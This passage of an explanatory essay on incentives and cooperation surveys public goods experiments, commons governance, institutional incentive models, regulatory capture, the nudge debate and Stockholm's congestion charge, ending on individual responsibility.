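An incentive can also change how people treat those who don't cooperate. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, had 136 people, mostly students, play the four-player game at Harvard with the same 20 tokens and return of 0.4. They played six ordinary rounds, then six in new groups where each player could see what the others gave and pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player.

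In 19 of the 34 groups, each contributed token also earned a 1 percent chance of winning 20 tokens. That chance was worth 0.2 tokens on average, so the cost of contributing a token fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

| | Average contribution without the reward | Average contribution with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Players could not punish | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Players could punish | 14.2 | 15.0 |

The reward raised contributions by more than 4 tokens when players could not punish each other, but made no significant difference when they could. Contributions still had room to rise towards 20, but players punished less severely when there was a reward. Those who gave less than the rest of their group received 2.59 punishment points on average, compared with 4.34 without the reward. They also raised their later contributions by less for each point received than they did without the reward.

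Fuster and Meier think players punish low contributors partly out of anger at being worse off than them. The reward narrowed that gap, so contributors had less to be angry about, and low contributors may have felt less guilty because they had already missed out on the reward. The reward did no overall harm in the experiment, because the savings from milder punishment roughly offset its cost. But an employer who adds a bonus where colleagues already push each other to work hard may get little extra effort for the money.

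### Combining a message with a sanction

In March 2002 Ireland began charging shoppers a levy of 15 cents at the till for each plastic carrier bag. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that bag use fell by 94 percent within two weeks, and think the levy strengthened people's moral motives. They contrast it with the fine in Haifa. The Irish government ran a large publicity campaign first, whereas the day-care centres gave parents little explanation. A shopper also takes a bag deliberately and in front of other people, while a parent may be late because of traffic, and few others notice.

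The price could explain much of the fall without any change in values. Frank Convery, Simon McDonnell and Susana Ferreira reported in 2007 that people surveyed before the levy were willing to pay an average of only about 2.4 cents for a bag. The levy was six times as high, and reusable bags were easy to find. Use later rose from about 20 bags per person a year to about 30, and the government raised the levy to 22 cents in 2007. If the levy had permanently changed people's values, the government might not have needed to raise it.

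Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more flexible combination in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). An inspector who finds a firm breaking a rule first explains the problem and asks the firm to fix it. If that fails, the regulator sends a formal warning, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or withdraws the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator returns to persuasion. Firms that want to obey the law aren't treated as criminals, and the others know that penalties will follow if they ignore the request.

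Starting with persuasion also saves effort. Suppose an agency finds 100 firms breaking a safety rule. Explaining the rule takes an inspector one day per firm and persuades 70 of them, while a prosecution takes ten days and always works. Prosecuting every firm would take 1,000 days, but explaining the rule to all of them first and prosecuting the remaining 30 would take 400.

The weakness of starting with persuasion is that a firm may expect nothing worse than a conversation the first time an inspector catches it. In Becker's deterrence formula, the expected penalty for a first offence is then zero. This matters less for a factory that inspectors visit every few months than for a builder they may meet once in ten years. It matters most when a single offence could kill someone. Braithwaite has since described persuasion as a starting point that regulators can skip if they have a strong reason.

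Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied how inspectors' attitudes affected Australian nursing homes in 1994. Homes complied better with the law two years later if their inspectors believed in expressing clear disapproval while treating managers with respect. Compliance worsened where inspectors stigmatised managers. However, the study did not assign inspectors to homes at random, so the homes may have differed in other ways.

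## Rules and punishments that groups run themselves

People who share a pasture or a fishing ground can agree on limits, watch each other and punish anyone who takes too much, rather than only asking each other to hold back or waiting for a government to fine them. Real herdsmen, fishers and farmers have done this for centuries, though the herdsmen in Hardin's example never try it. It works only if some of them will take on the burden of punishing, even though everyone shares the benefit.

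### Paying to punish

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested whether people would pay that cost. In Zurich, 112 students played ten rounds of the ordinary four-player game and ten rounds with an extra stage. In that stage, each player saw what the others had given and could assign them up to ten points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for the round by a tenth. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and later ones cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for all ten. Some students stayed in the same group, while others changed groups every round.

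A selfish player would never pay to punish in the last round, because she would gain nothing from it. Everyone can foresee this, so selfish players have no reason to punish in earlier rounds or to fear punishment. If all players were selfish, they would therefore contribute nothing, with or without the punishment stage. The table shows what the students gave on average, out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
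|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of students gave everything in the last round with punishment, and 53 percent gave nothing in the last round without it. When the rounds with punishment came second, contributions jumped in the first of them, before anyone had punished, so free riders must have expected punishment. They were right to expect it, because in these groups a player who gave over 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of her earnings.

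In the first round, groups earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it. Once free riders had learned that the threat was real, the others had to punish them less often. By the last round, groups that had stayed together earned about 20 percent more than without punishment, and groups that had not earned 10 percent more. In Berkeley, however, giving declined despite punishment until students also read a moral message.

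Fehr and Gächter think anger drives people to punish. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 francs when the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18. The median student put their anger at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the students imagined being the free rider, they expected even more anger from the others. Anger makes the threat of punishment believable, because an angry person may carry it out even at a loss.

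### Punishing people who cooperate

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. This time a punisher paid 1 token to take away 3. With punishment available, students in the most cooperative city gave 90 percent of their tokens on average, and those in the least cooperative gave 29 percent.

Students everywhere punished people who gave less than they did. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, they also punished people who had given as much as they had or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Where it was common, free riders responded less to punishment, perhaps because giving more offered them little protection. Revenge seems to be one motive, since students who had just lost tokens to punishment did more antisocial punishing in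 the next round. They couldn't see who had punished them, but they could guess it was the high contributors.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The evidence is a correlation across students from only 16 cities, so it can't show that either weakness causes antisocial punishment.

The label "antisocial" also covers some punishment that isn't an attack on cooperators. If two students both give nothing and one punishes the other, the punishment counts as antisocial because the target gave as much as the punisher. In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2024) therefore reanalysed the data by how much each target gave, regardless of what the punisher gave. Giving more didn't bring more punishment in any city. In most it brought less, although in Riyadh and Muscat it made no significant difference. Andrews also found that in many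 cities, people who contributed were no more likely to punish than people who didn't, so a group can't assume that its most generous members will enforce its rules.

### Who pays for punishment?

Most of the Zurich students who were punished in a group that stayed together gave more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens. An extra 4.6 tokens in the common project bring each member 1.84. A member who paid 2 tokens to punish is therefore slightly worse off after that round, while two others who paid nothing are each 1.84 better off. The higher contributions may last long enough to repay her, but she would have gained more by leaving the punishment to someone else. If everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. The problem is worse in groups that change every round, because the whole benefit goes to people the punisher may never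 meet again.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, express the problem in a simple formula. In their model, people meet in pairs, and

punisher's average earnings = plain cooperator's average earnings − cost of punishing × share of free riders.

If punishing a free rider lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.6 and 30 percent of the population are free riders, a punisher's average payoff per meeting is 0.18 lower than that of someone who cooperates but never punishes. If people copy whoever has the higher payoff, punishers become rarer and free riders have less to fear. The gap shrinks as the share of free riders falls and disappears when none are left, so punishers are at the smallest disadvantage in groups that have little need for punishment.

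People may punish selfish behaviour at their own expense because doing so earns them a good reputation. In experiments that Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, people entrusted more money to someone who had paid to punish selfishness towards a third person, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. Punishing earned them less extra trust when people could also see whether they had helped others directly. Punishment can also improve someone's reputation only if other people learn of it, which is more likely for a villager than for a driver in a large city.

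Members can also pay in advance into a fund for punishing free riders and anyone who hasn't paid. When members punish individually, nobody can tell who is unwilling to do it until someone breaks a rule, but a missing payment is visible at once. However, members pay for enforcement even when everyone behaves. In a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, pooled punishment could replace individual punishment despite being less efficient, provided that it also targeted people who didn't pay.

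People may also choose to live under penalties once they have seen how others behave without them. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let students choose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Most avoided the first group initially, but by the end about 93 percent had joined it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offered the same choice to language models available in early 2025, with seven copies of one model playing together. Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the group with sanctions and gave about as much to the common pool as people did, though it mostly used rewards. o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, chose that group 28 percent of the time and gave about 5 of its 20 tokens.

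A group can also pay someone to watch for rule-breaking. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 banned villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so enforcing the rule was in his own interest. A monitor paid this way might invent offences, but that is harder in a small village where everyone can count the cows.

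### Shared land near Mount Fuji

Törbel is one of the cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She compared groups that had managed a shared resource for generations with groups that had failed, and looked for features the successful ones had in common. Margaret McKean had studied three Japanese villages near Mount Fuji that show how those features fit together. For centuries, farmers there cut grass, thatch and firewood on mountain land they owned jointly.

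The villages let only recognised households use the land, and each household had one share however many people lived in it. Every household also had to help with maintenance, such as the yearly burning of the grassland, and the villages kept records of who turned up.

The rules on how much to take depended on the plant and the season. The headman chose the day when cutting could begin. In the village of Hirano, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder. They waited for the temple bell, then moved across the field in a line. After the grass had dried, they tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for the stacks, so a household couldn't get more by starting early or cutting faster.

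Villagers also decided who would keep watch. Some villages employed guards, called detectives, who patrolled the land on horseback in pairs, and others made the young men take turns. For a small offence, a detective could demand cash or sake from the offender and keep it. This gave him a reason to patrol and made the first penalty mild.

A more serious offender lost what he had cut, along with his tools and his horse, and had to pay the village to get them back, with a higher fine for the horse than for the tools. The whole village could ostracise someone who kept breaking the rules, and finally banish him. The villages could also be lenient. Once, a detective caught members of leading households cutting poles before the opening day. They said the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables, and the village settled for a donation to its school.

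These villages followed five of Ostrom's eight design principles. They had clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, a say for users in making the rules, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started low and rose. The other three principles are a cheap way to settle disputes, a government that respects the group's right to organise, and, for large resources, small groups nested within larger ones.

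Low first penalties make sense if most people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others do. A fine of a jug of sake didn't cost an offender much, but it showed him that someone was watching and reassured his neighbours that others weren't getting away with cheating. A harsh fine might have turned a farmer who broke a rule in a bad year against the whole system.

### Do the principles work elsewhere?

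Ostrom derived the principles from cases whose outcomes she already knew, so they needed testing on others. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of community resource management and found that the evidence supported the principles well. They suggested splitting three of the principles in two. For example, a group needs to know both who its members are and where the resource ends, and it may have settled only one. Case studies like these can't rule out that communities whose members already trust each other find it easier both to adopt good rules and to protect their forests.

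Tara Slough and colleagues avoided this problem for one principle in trials published in 2021. In six countries, they introduced community monitoring of forests or water in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring. The monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased users' satisfaction. The trials lasted about a year and changed one feature of a system, whereas Ostrom's villages had developed all the features of their systems together over generations.

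Rules that groups run themselves are harder to apply at a larger scale. Ostrom's cases involved between about 50 and 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on the resource. They could see each other's fields, meet to change a rule and keep outsiders away. A fishing fleet that can move to another ocean has less reason to protect the one it is in. Nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere, whether to keep outsiders away or to punish it for breaking a rule.

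Self-government can extend somewhat further when it is nested within larger institutions. Ostrom also studied groundwater near Los Angeles, where cities and companies were pumping water faster than rain replaced it. In 1937, Pasadena sued the other users of the Raymond Basin, and almost all of them negotiated a settlement to cut their pumping by the same proportion. The court made the agreement binding, and an official recorded and reported how much each user pumped. The users wrote the main terms themselves, but they relied on a court and an official monitor that a remote village might not have had.

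### How cheaply can an outside institution help?

Several recent models ask what it would cost such an institution to sustain cooperation. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, assume that *N* people interact in pairs and tend to copy anyone who earns more. An outside institution knows how many are cooperating and can either pay every cooperator or fine every free rider. To keep people cooperating for at least a share *s* of the time, the payment or fine must be at least

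*D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / (*b* × (*N* − 1)),

where *D* is how much more a free rider earns than a cooperator on average, and *b* measures how closely people follow differences in earnings when they copy each other.

In one example, two cooperators who meet earn 2 each and two free riders earn 1 each, while a free rider who meets a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. For ten people, *D* is then about 1.78. If *b* is 1, the institution needs an incentive of 1.78 to get cooperation half of the time, 2.02 for 90 percent and 2.29 for 99 percent. Most of the incentive is needed to cancel the advantage of free riding, and a small increase beyond that point raises cooperation a lot.

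How much an institution spends depends on whether it rewards cooperators or fines free riders. When people almost always copy the higher earner and the incentive is big enough to make cooperating more profitable, rewards cost *N* − 1 times as much as fines in a population of *N*, or 99 times as much in a population of 100. This is because nearly everyone cooperates, so the institution has many people to reward and hardly anyone to fine. If the incentive is too small to work, nearly everyone free rides and fines cost more. Duong and colleagues count only what the institution spends, and assume that it can identify every free rider. A real agency would also have to pay for detection, which is often the expensive part.

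Fines look less useful when people can refuse to join the agreement they enforce. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models pairs of firms that would do better by adopting different technologies. The firms can sign an agreement to do so, but they can also refuse to sign, or sign and then break it. An institution with a fixed budget per firm spends part of it rewarding firms that sign, and the rest either rewarding those that keep the agreement or punishing those that break it. Rewards for keeping the agreement usually produced more successful coordination than punishments for breaking it. The difference ranged from 31 percentage points in favour of rewards to 11 in favour of punishments, depending on the market and how the institution split its budget. Punishment applies only to firms that have signed, so it can discourage firms from signing.

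The model by Nguyen and colleagues adds people who punish or reward each other on their own initiative. They simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each of whom met four neighbours and tended to copy the successful ones. When an institution paid all the players who cooperated but did not punish or reward others, cooperation was no higher than without the institution. Paying the players who punished free riders raised cooperation most. Fining these players, as a state might fine vigilantes, almost eliminated it.

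These effects appeared only when punishment took much more from the target than from the punisher. When a punisher paid 0.6 to take away 1, cooperation collapsed under every policy, but when the same 0.6 took away 3, some of it survived. The policy with the most cooperation wasn't always the best for the population, because each punishment leaves both the punisher and the target poorer. Rewards between players did less for cooperation but more for total earnings.

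### Obeying rules that seem legitimate

Real people seem to care who made the rules, unlike the players in these models, who respond to what they and others earn. In a 2010 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, students voted on whether to fine people who took advantage of a cooperative partner. A computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the decision itself. Students cooperated more under the fine when their vote had introduced it than when the computer had imposed it, although the payoffs were identical. This was true even among students who had voted the same way.

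The psychologist Tom Tyler calls an authority legitimate if people feel they ought to obey it, whether or not it could punish them. In 1984 he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and he interviewed about half of them again a year later. Among people who thought they were equally likely to be caught, those who saw the police and courts as more legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly and listened to them than on whether they had won their case.

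In Tyler's analysis, the perceived risk of being caught added little to predictions of whether people obeyed the law once he had taken their other attitudes into account. The best predictor was whether they thought the act itself was wrong, and legitimacy was a much weaker one. The survey can't show whether a city could do without penalties, because nearly everyone he interviewed lived with some risk of being caught. It also relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and those who obey the law for other reasons may come to think well of the police.

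A randomised trial that David Weisburd and colleagues published in 2022 gives a better idea of what fair treatment can add to ordinary enforcement. They chose 120 high-crime places in three American cities. Half got officers with a week's training in treating people respectfully and explaining decisions, and the other half got officers without it. Recorded crime was 14 percent lower in the places with trained officers, although those officers made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Residents there were less likely to say that the police harassed people, but they didn't see the police as significantly more legitimate. The trial therefore gives clearer support to Tyler's advice on how officers should behave than to his explanation of why it works.

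## Who changes the rules, and what persuasion does there

Moral appeals may be weak, but somebody has to get a better rule adopted before it can change anyone's behaviour. A good rule is itself a public good. A woman who campaigns for a pollution tax gives up her evenings and some of her money, but breathes the same air as a neighbour who stayed at home. Likewise, when people punish free riders at their own expense, others benefit without sharing that expense. If most people won't make a lasting sacrifice for a public good when asked, it is hard to see why they would make one to get a rule adopted. Hardin's remedy was coercion that a majority agrees to, but he said little about who would get the majority to agree.

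### Why small groups often defeat large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of who organises to change the rules. He argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually organise, while a large group whose members each have little at stake often won't, even if it has more at stake in total.

In an invented example, a law that keeps out cheap foreign sugar costs each of 10 million households $6 and earns each of four domestic producers $12 million. Repeal would save households $60 million in total and cost the producers $48 million. Either side can shift the chance of repeal by 10 percentage points by spending $1 million on a campaign. That shift is worth $1.2 million to each producer, so any one of them will pay for the whole campaign even if the other three contribute nothing. A household that donates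 $20 shifts the chance by 0.0002 percentage points, which is worth about a thousandth of a cent to it.

Olson thought large groups mostly organise by offering members something non-members can't have. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau partly for its cheap insurance, and their fees also paid for lobbying.

Taken literally, the theory predicts less collective action than actually occurs. Millions of people vote, and mass movements have won civil rights and environmental laws. A few tobacco companies had a great deal at stake, but they eventually lost to the public on taxes and smoking bans. Smoking fell from 42 percent of American adults in 1965 to below 15 percent. Chater and Loewenstein consider this perhaps the best evidence that reformers can overcome corporate interests.

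Concern for other people may explain some of these victories, because a political donation can do far more good than it costs. In the four-player game, a player contributes only if she values the others' tokens at more than half of her own. In the sugar example, a $20 donation is worth an average of $120 to households in total. A donor who ignores the producers' losses will give if she values a dollar for other households at more than a sixth of a dollar for herself. An appeal to support a campaign could therefore persuade people who would keep all their tokens in the game, as long as the campaign does affect the law and they believe it does.

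### Regulatory capture

Industries also try to influence regulation once it exists. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry often wants to be regulated, because the state can do things for it that it can't do itself, such as keeping out new competitors. In return, politicians get votes and money. When an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, economists call it regulatory capture. In a commentary on Chater and Loewenstein's article, Samuel Johnson and Jason Dana give the example of US airlines, whose fares regulators kept far above the competitive level until 1978.

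Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled capture in 1991 as a problem of hidden information. In the earlier example of the treatment plant, a low-cost firm makes $10 million under a fixed price. An inspector who discovered and reported the firm's costs would wipe out that profit, so the firm would pay up to $10 million for her silence, perhaps through a well-paid job later. Under the menu of contracts, the same firm makes only $5 million, so it would pay at most that much. A government that fears capture may therefore prefer weaker incentives.

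### Companies and personal responsibility

Chater and Loewenstein argue that companies lobby against taxes and regulation but also protect themselves less directly, by encouraging the public to see a problem as one of personal conduct. In their view, behavioural scientists then help by designing ways for individuals to behave better, which achieve little. Chater and Loewenstein include themselves in this criticism, having spent about two decades on such work. They don't blame greed for the companies' conduct, since executives also respond to the rules they work under.

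*The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from Chater and Loewenstein's 2026 book *It's on You*, begins with a famous 1971 television advertisement. An actor in Native American costume paddles a canoe through floating rubbish, comes ashore beside a busy road, and sheds a tear when a driver throws litter from a car. The advertisement ends with the words "People start pollution. People can stop it."

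The advertisement came from Keep America Beautiful, an organisation that drinks and packaging companies had founded and funded, among them the American Can Company and the Owens-Illinois Glass Company. An advertising agency made the film without charging a fee, and broadcasters donated the airtime. The same industries were fighting laws that would make shoppers pay a deposit on bottles and cans. Oregon still passed the first modern deposit law in the year the advertisement appeared, and nine more states had followed by 1986, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the advertisement.

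Their other main example is the carbon footprint, which the 2023 article says the oil company BP promoted. In 2004 nearly 300,000 people used BP's online calculator to work out their footprints, and BP urged people in its advertisements to go on a "low carbon diet". Bittel quotes Loewenstein in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault* as saying that BP came up with the idea, but this overstates BP's role. William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed the broader "ecological footprint" in the early 1990s, and writers used the phrase "carbon footprint" before BP did.

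BP's motives are harder to establish than its spending. The article relies on the climate scientist Michael Mann, who sees the campaign as a way to divert attention from regulation. But in the late 1990s BP had left the main industry group opposing climate policy, and it had also tried out emissions trading among its own divisions, so it was not resisting every structural measure.

The connection to legislation is more direct with plastic bags. After San Jose, California, banned them, the number in its storm drains fell by 89 percent. When Chater and Loewenstein wrote, two states had banned plastic bags. Ten had forbidden their cities to do so, which Chater and Loewenstein attribute to industry lobbying.

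### Do individual solutions weaken support for rules?

Funding records can't show whether a campaign changed what the public wanted, but researchers have tested this with experiments on crowding out, which here means that attention to one policy weakens support for another. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped invent nudging, pointed out that critics had no evidence that nudges did this. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts how his remark prompted David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein to look for evidence.

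In the first of six experiments published in 2019, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Half could only accept or reject the tax. The others could also choose, with or without the tax, a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but some considered the nudge first. The table shows support for the tax in four of the six experiments.

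| Experiment | Tax alone, or before the nudge | Nudge also on offer, or before the tax |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Costs of the tax stressed, green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costs of the tax stressed, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 70% | 60% |
| Final experiment, with the nudge's small effect explained | 70% | 72% |

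The nudge for retirement savings made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have hoped the green nudge would make the tax unnecessary. In the first experiment, participants rated the nudge and the tax about equally effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Once the researchers explained how little the green nudge would achieve, support for the tax recovered, and most people still supported the nudge.

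Hagmann, Liao and colleagues propose in *Costly Distractions* that individual and structural solutions compete for limited attention. In their experiments, people who had read about individual solutions to a problem later suggested more individual solutions themselves and held individuals more responsible for the problem.

Thinking about one's own good deeds may have a similar effect. In an experiment Seth Werfel published in 2017, randomly chosen Japanese households filled in a checklist of what they did to save energy. They were then less willing than the other households to support a higher carbon tax. Werfel concluded that the checklist had made individual action seem more important relative to government regulation.

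Other studies have found little or no crowding out. In 2019 Alexander Maki and colleagues combined 77 estimates of how encouraging one environmentally friendly act affects others. The average effect on support for environmental policies was negative, but only about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Chater and Loewenstein call this a small negative effect, while one group of their critics calls it no effect. For practical purposes the critics are right, although an average near zero can also result from positive and negative effects that cancel out.

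In 2021, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found, as in Japan, that people who recalled their past environmental actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. But the effect disappeared and even reversed when people also reflected on how those actions fitted their values. People may want less from the government if they think they have done their share, but more if they see themselves as someone who cares about the environment.

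The claim also failed a recent test in two very different countries. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies, either mostly individual or mostly structural. The second was a stronger test with over 600 members of the Australian public. Some rated eight individual measures to save energy, some rated eight structural ones, and the rest took a science quiz. Reading about individual measures did not reduce support for structural policies in either experiment.

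Unlike those in the 2019 experiments, these participants didn't have to decide on a tax just after hearing about a cheap alternative. They also generally thought structural policies more effective to begin with. The results are compatible if an individual measure weakens support for a rule mainly when people overestimate the measure's effect and see it as a substitute for the rule. Advertisements like BP's might encourage both mistakes, but none of these experiments tested a real campaign that ran for years.

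### The argument over nudges

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler, dismisses the worry about crowding out. He says he has worked on more than 2,000 American regulations and knows of no case in which a nudge prevented a stronger measure. He doubts that anyone could blame BP's calculator for the lack of a US carbon tax, and thinks nudges are more likely to alert officials to a problem. He also objects that the policies at issue involve trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree. Behavioural science has often supported rules directly. For example, officials justified fuel economy standards partly by arguing that car buyers pay too little attention to future fuel costs.

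Thaler points out that researchers can test only what governments let them test. No nudge unit could impose a carbon tax on half a country, so these units may have tested mostly letters and reminders because they weren't allowed to try anything more ambitious. He also rejects one of Chater and Loewenstein's main examples, the American shift from company pensions to individual retirement accounts. Almost no employers were creating traditional pensions any more, so he doubts that automatic enrolment in the new accounts stopped the old schemes from coming back.

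In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein reply that other senior officials have told them of cases where the promise of a nudge did weaken support for reform. They also say they never claimed that behavioural scientists are a major reason for the lack of progress on climate change. On pensions, they argue that treating retirement as a matter of personal saving is part of the problem. In 2019, nearly half of Americans aged 55 to 64 had no individual retirement account through an employer, and the median balance among those with one was $144,000.

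Neither side's recollections can resolve this, because an official may never hear about a bill that nobody proposed. Researchers could compare places that adopted a nudge early with similar places that didn't, and record which of them later passed a tax or a ban. Until someone does this, the experiments show that nudges can reduce support for rules in a survey, but not that they have prevented many rules from becoming law.

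Johnson and Dana agree that rules change behaviour more than nudges do, but consider this a reason for greater caution. A bad nudge wastes some money, whereas a bad rule can harm everyone it applies to, and the interest groups that exploit nudges also help to write regulations. They add that politicians and voters make mistakes just as consumers do. For example, many voters favour trade restrictions that economists think do more harm than good. Chater and Loewenstein accept the warning, but reply that powerful interests have shaped the worst regulations, so reformers need to build support for better ones.

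### Stockholm's congestion charge

A rule can change before the public supports it. In the 2002 election campaign, Stockholm's future mayor promised not to introduce a congestion charge. But Sweden's national government needed the votes of the small Green Party, which demanded a trial. During the trial, from January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they entered or left the inner city at busy times, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth.

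Shortly before the trial, surveys found that about 36 percent of residents supported the charge. In September 2006, 53 percent of the city's voters chose to keep it. The government made it permanent in 2007, and by 2011 support had reached about 70 percent.

Experience of the charge probably caused much of the change. Drivers saw shorter queues, and many found the charge less of a burden than they had expected. But the trial also brought extra buses, and politicians later agreed to spend the revenue on roads, which may have won over some motorists. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes in 2006, and most rejected the charge.

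In Britain, voters in Edinburgh and Greater Manchester had to decide on a congestion charge before trying one. In Edinburgh, 74 percent voted against it in 2005, and in Greater Manchester, 79 percent did in 2008. Trying a charge first doesn't guarantee majority support, though. Gothenburg introduced one in 2013, and surveys found that support then rose, but 57 percent of voters still opposed it in 2014.

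One successful rule can also make people more willing to accept others. After England introduced a charge for plastic bags in 2015, Gregory Thomas and colleagues found greater support for other charges to reduce plastic waste. Reformers may therefore need to do less persuading than early opinion polls suggest. If they win enough support for a trial, its results may persuade people who would not have believed a prediction.

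### Which appeals produce political action?

The philosophers Michael Brownstein, Alex Madva and Daniel Kelly argue that it makes no sense to prioritise changing systems over changing individuals, because each depends on the other. Laws change only when enough citizens, activists and politicians understand what is wrong with them and want something different. In their commentary on Chater and Loewenstein's article, they cite corporate campaigns as evidence, since companies would have no reason to spend so much on influencing public opinion if it had no effect on the rules.

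They also suggest that researchers sometimes turn to individual solutions because reform has already failed. Large majorities in Chicago want stricter gun laws, but guns come in from neighbouring states with looser laws, and the Supreme Court has struck down some of the city's restrictions. A programme that helps young men control their anger may then be the best thing the city can do for now. But some kinds of individual action are more useful than others. A nudge to use less electricity and a nudge to join a local climate group both target individuals, but only the second is likely to help change the rules.

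Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested how well moral appeals persuade citizens to vote. They sent letters to 80,000 randomly chosen households and compared them with 100,000 households that received none. Turnout was 29.7 percent among people who received no letter and 31.5 percent among those reminded that voting is a civic duty. Another version of the letter listed whether the recipients and their neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and promised an updated list after this one. It raised turnout to 37.8 percent, an effect more than four times as large as the reminder's. Recipients of this version risked a loss of standing if they didn't vote, so it was an incentive as well as an appeal.

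Legislators respond to people who contact them, even though a few hundred extra votes seldom change a law. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents in favour of a bill against bullying in schools. They reported in 2015 that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. An appeal that persuades a small share of the public to call their legislators can therefore have a large effect, whereas the same share of households taking shorter showers would hardly change a reservoir's level.

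Telling people that many others will join a protest can make them less likely to join. Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march in 2016 and told some of them how many fellow students planned to go. Students who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go. By contrast, conditional cooperators in a public goods game contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. The students may have felt that the march would succeed without them, so an organiser might do better to explain why each person is needed.

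Another advantage of political appeals over requests for daily restraint is that their effect doesn't need to last. The requests near Kyoto worked for only a few days, but that can be long enough to get people to vote. Once a rule passes, it also applies to everyone who ignored the appeal. But the companies that opposed it still have as much at stake, and its supporters may have stopped campaigning. Australia's carbon price lasted two years before a new government repealed it in 2014.

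## What individuals are responsible for when incentives drive the outcome

When incentives explain a bad outcome, people often conclude that nobody is to blame for it. The full argument has five steps.

1. The incentives in a situation lead most people to act badly.
2. So almost anyone in that situation would act badly.
3. So the people in it have no real choice.
4. Nobody is to blame for something they had no real choice about.
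5. So nobody in that situation is to blame.

The first step is often true and the fourth is plausible, but the second is stronger than the evidence usually supports. Danish taxpayers declared nearly two-thirds of the income that only they knew about, though they could have hidden it at little risk. In Haifa, most parents still collected their children on time when being late cost only 10 shekels.

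The main mistake is in the third step. An insurer can predict fairly accurately how many customers will exaggerate a claim next year, but each customer can still decide to be honest. Even an accurate prediction about one person doesn't show that she had no choice. If you know a friend well, you may be certain that she will hand in a wallet she finds, but she still deserves credit for doing it.

Incentives sometimes excuse people. A bank clerk who hands over cash at gunpoint could refuse, but nobody blames her for complying, because she might be killed if she refused. A clerk who hands over cash in return for a share of it is also responding to an incentive, but he has no such excuse. Whether an incentive excuses someone depends on how much they would have lost or suffered by refusing, and how much a person ought to bear. If nearly everyone gives in, that is some evidence that refusing is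 hard, but it doesn't show how much a person ought to bear.

Another version of the argument replaces the claim about choice with the claim that one person's restraint would make no difference. It would excuse even people who could easily have held back.

### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers someone who drives a car that uses a lot of fuel, just for fun. He examines one moral principle after another and finds none that shows the driver is obliged to stay at home. Climate change will happen whether or not she goes, and her drive would not cause it on its own.

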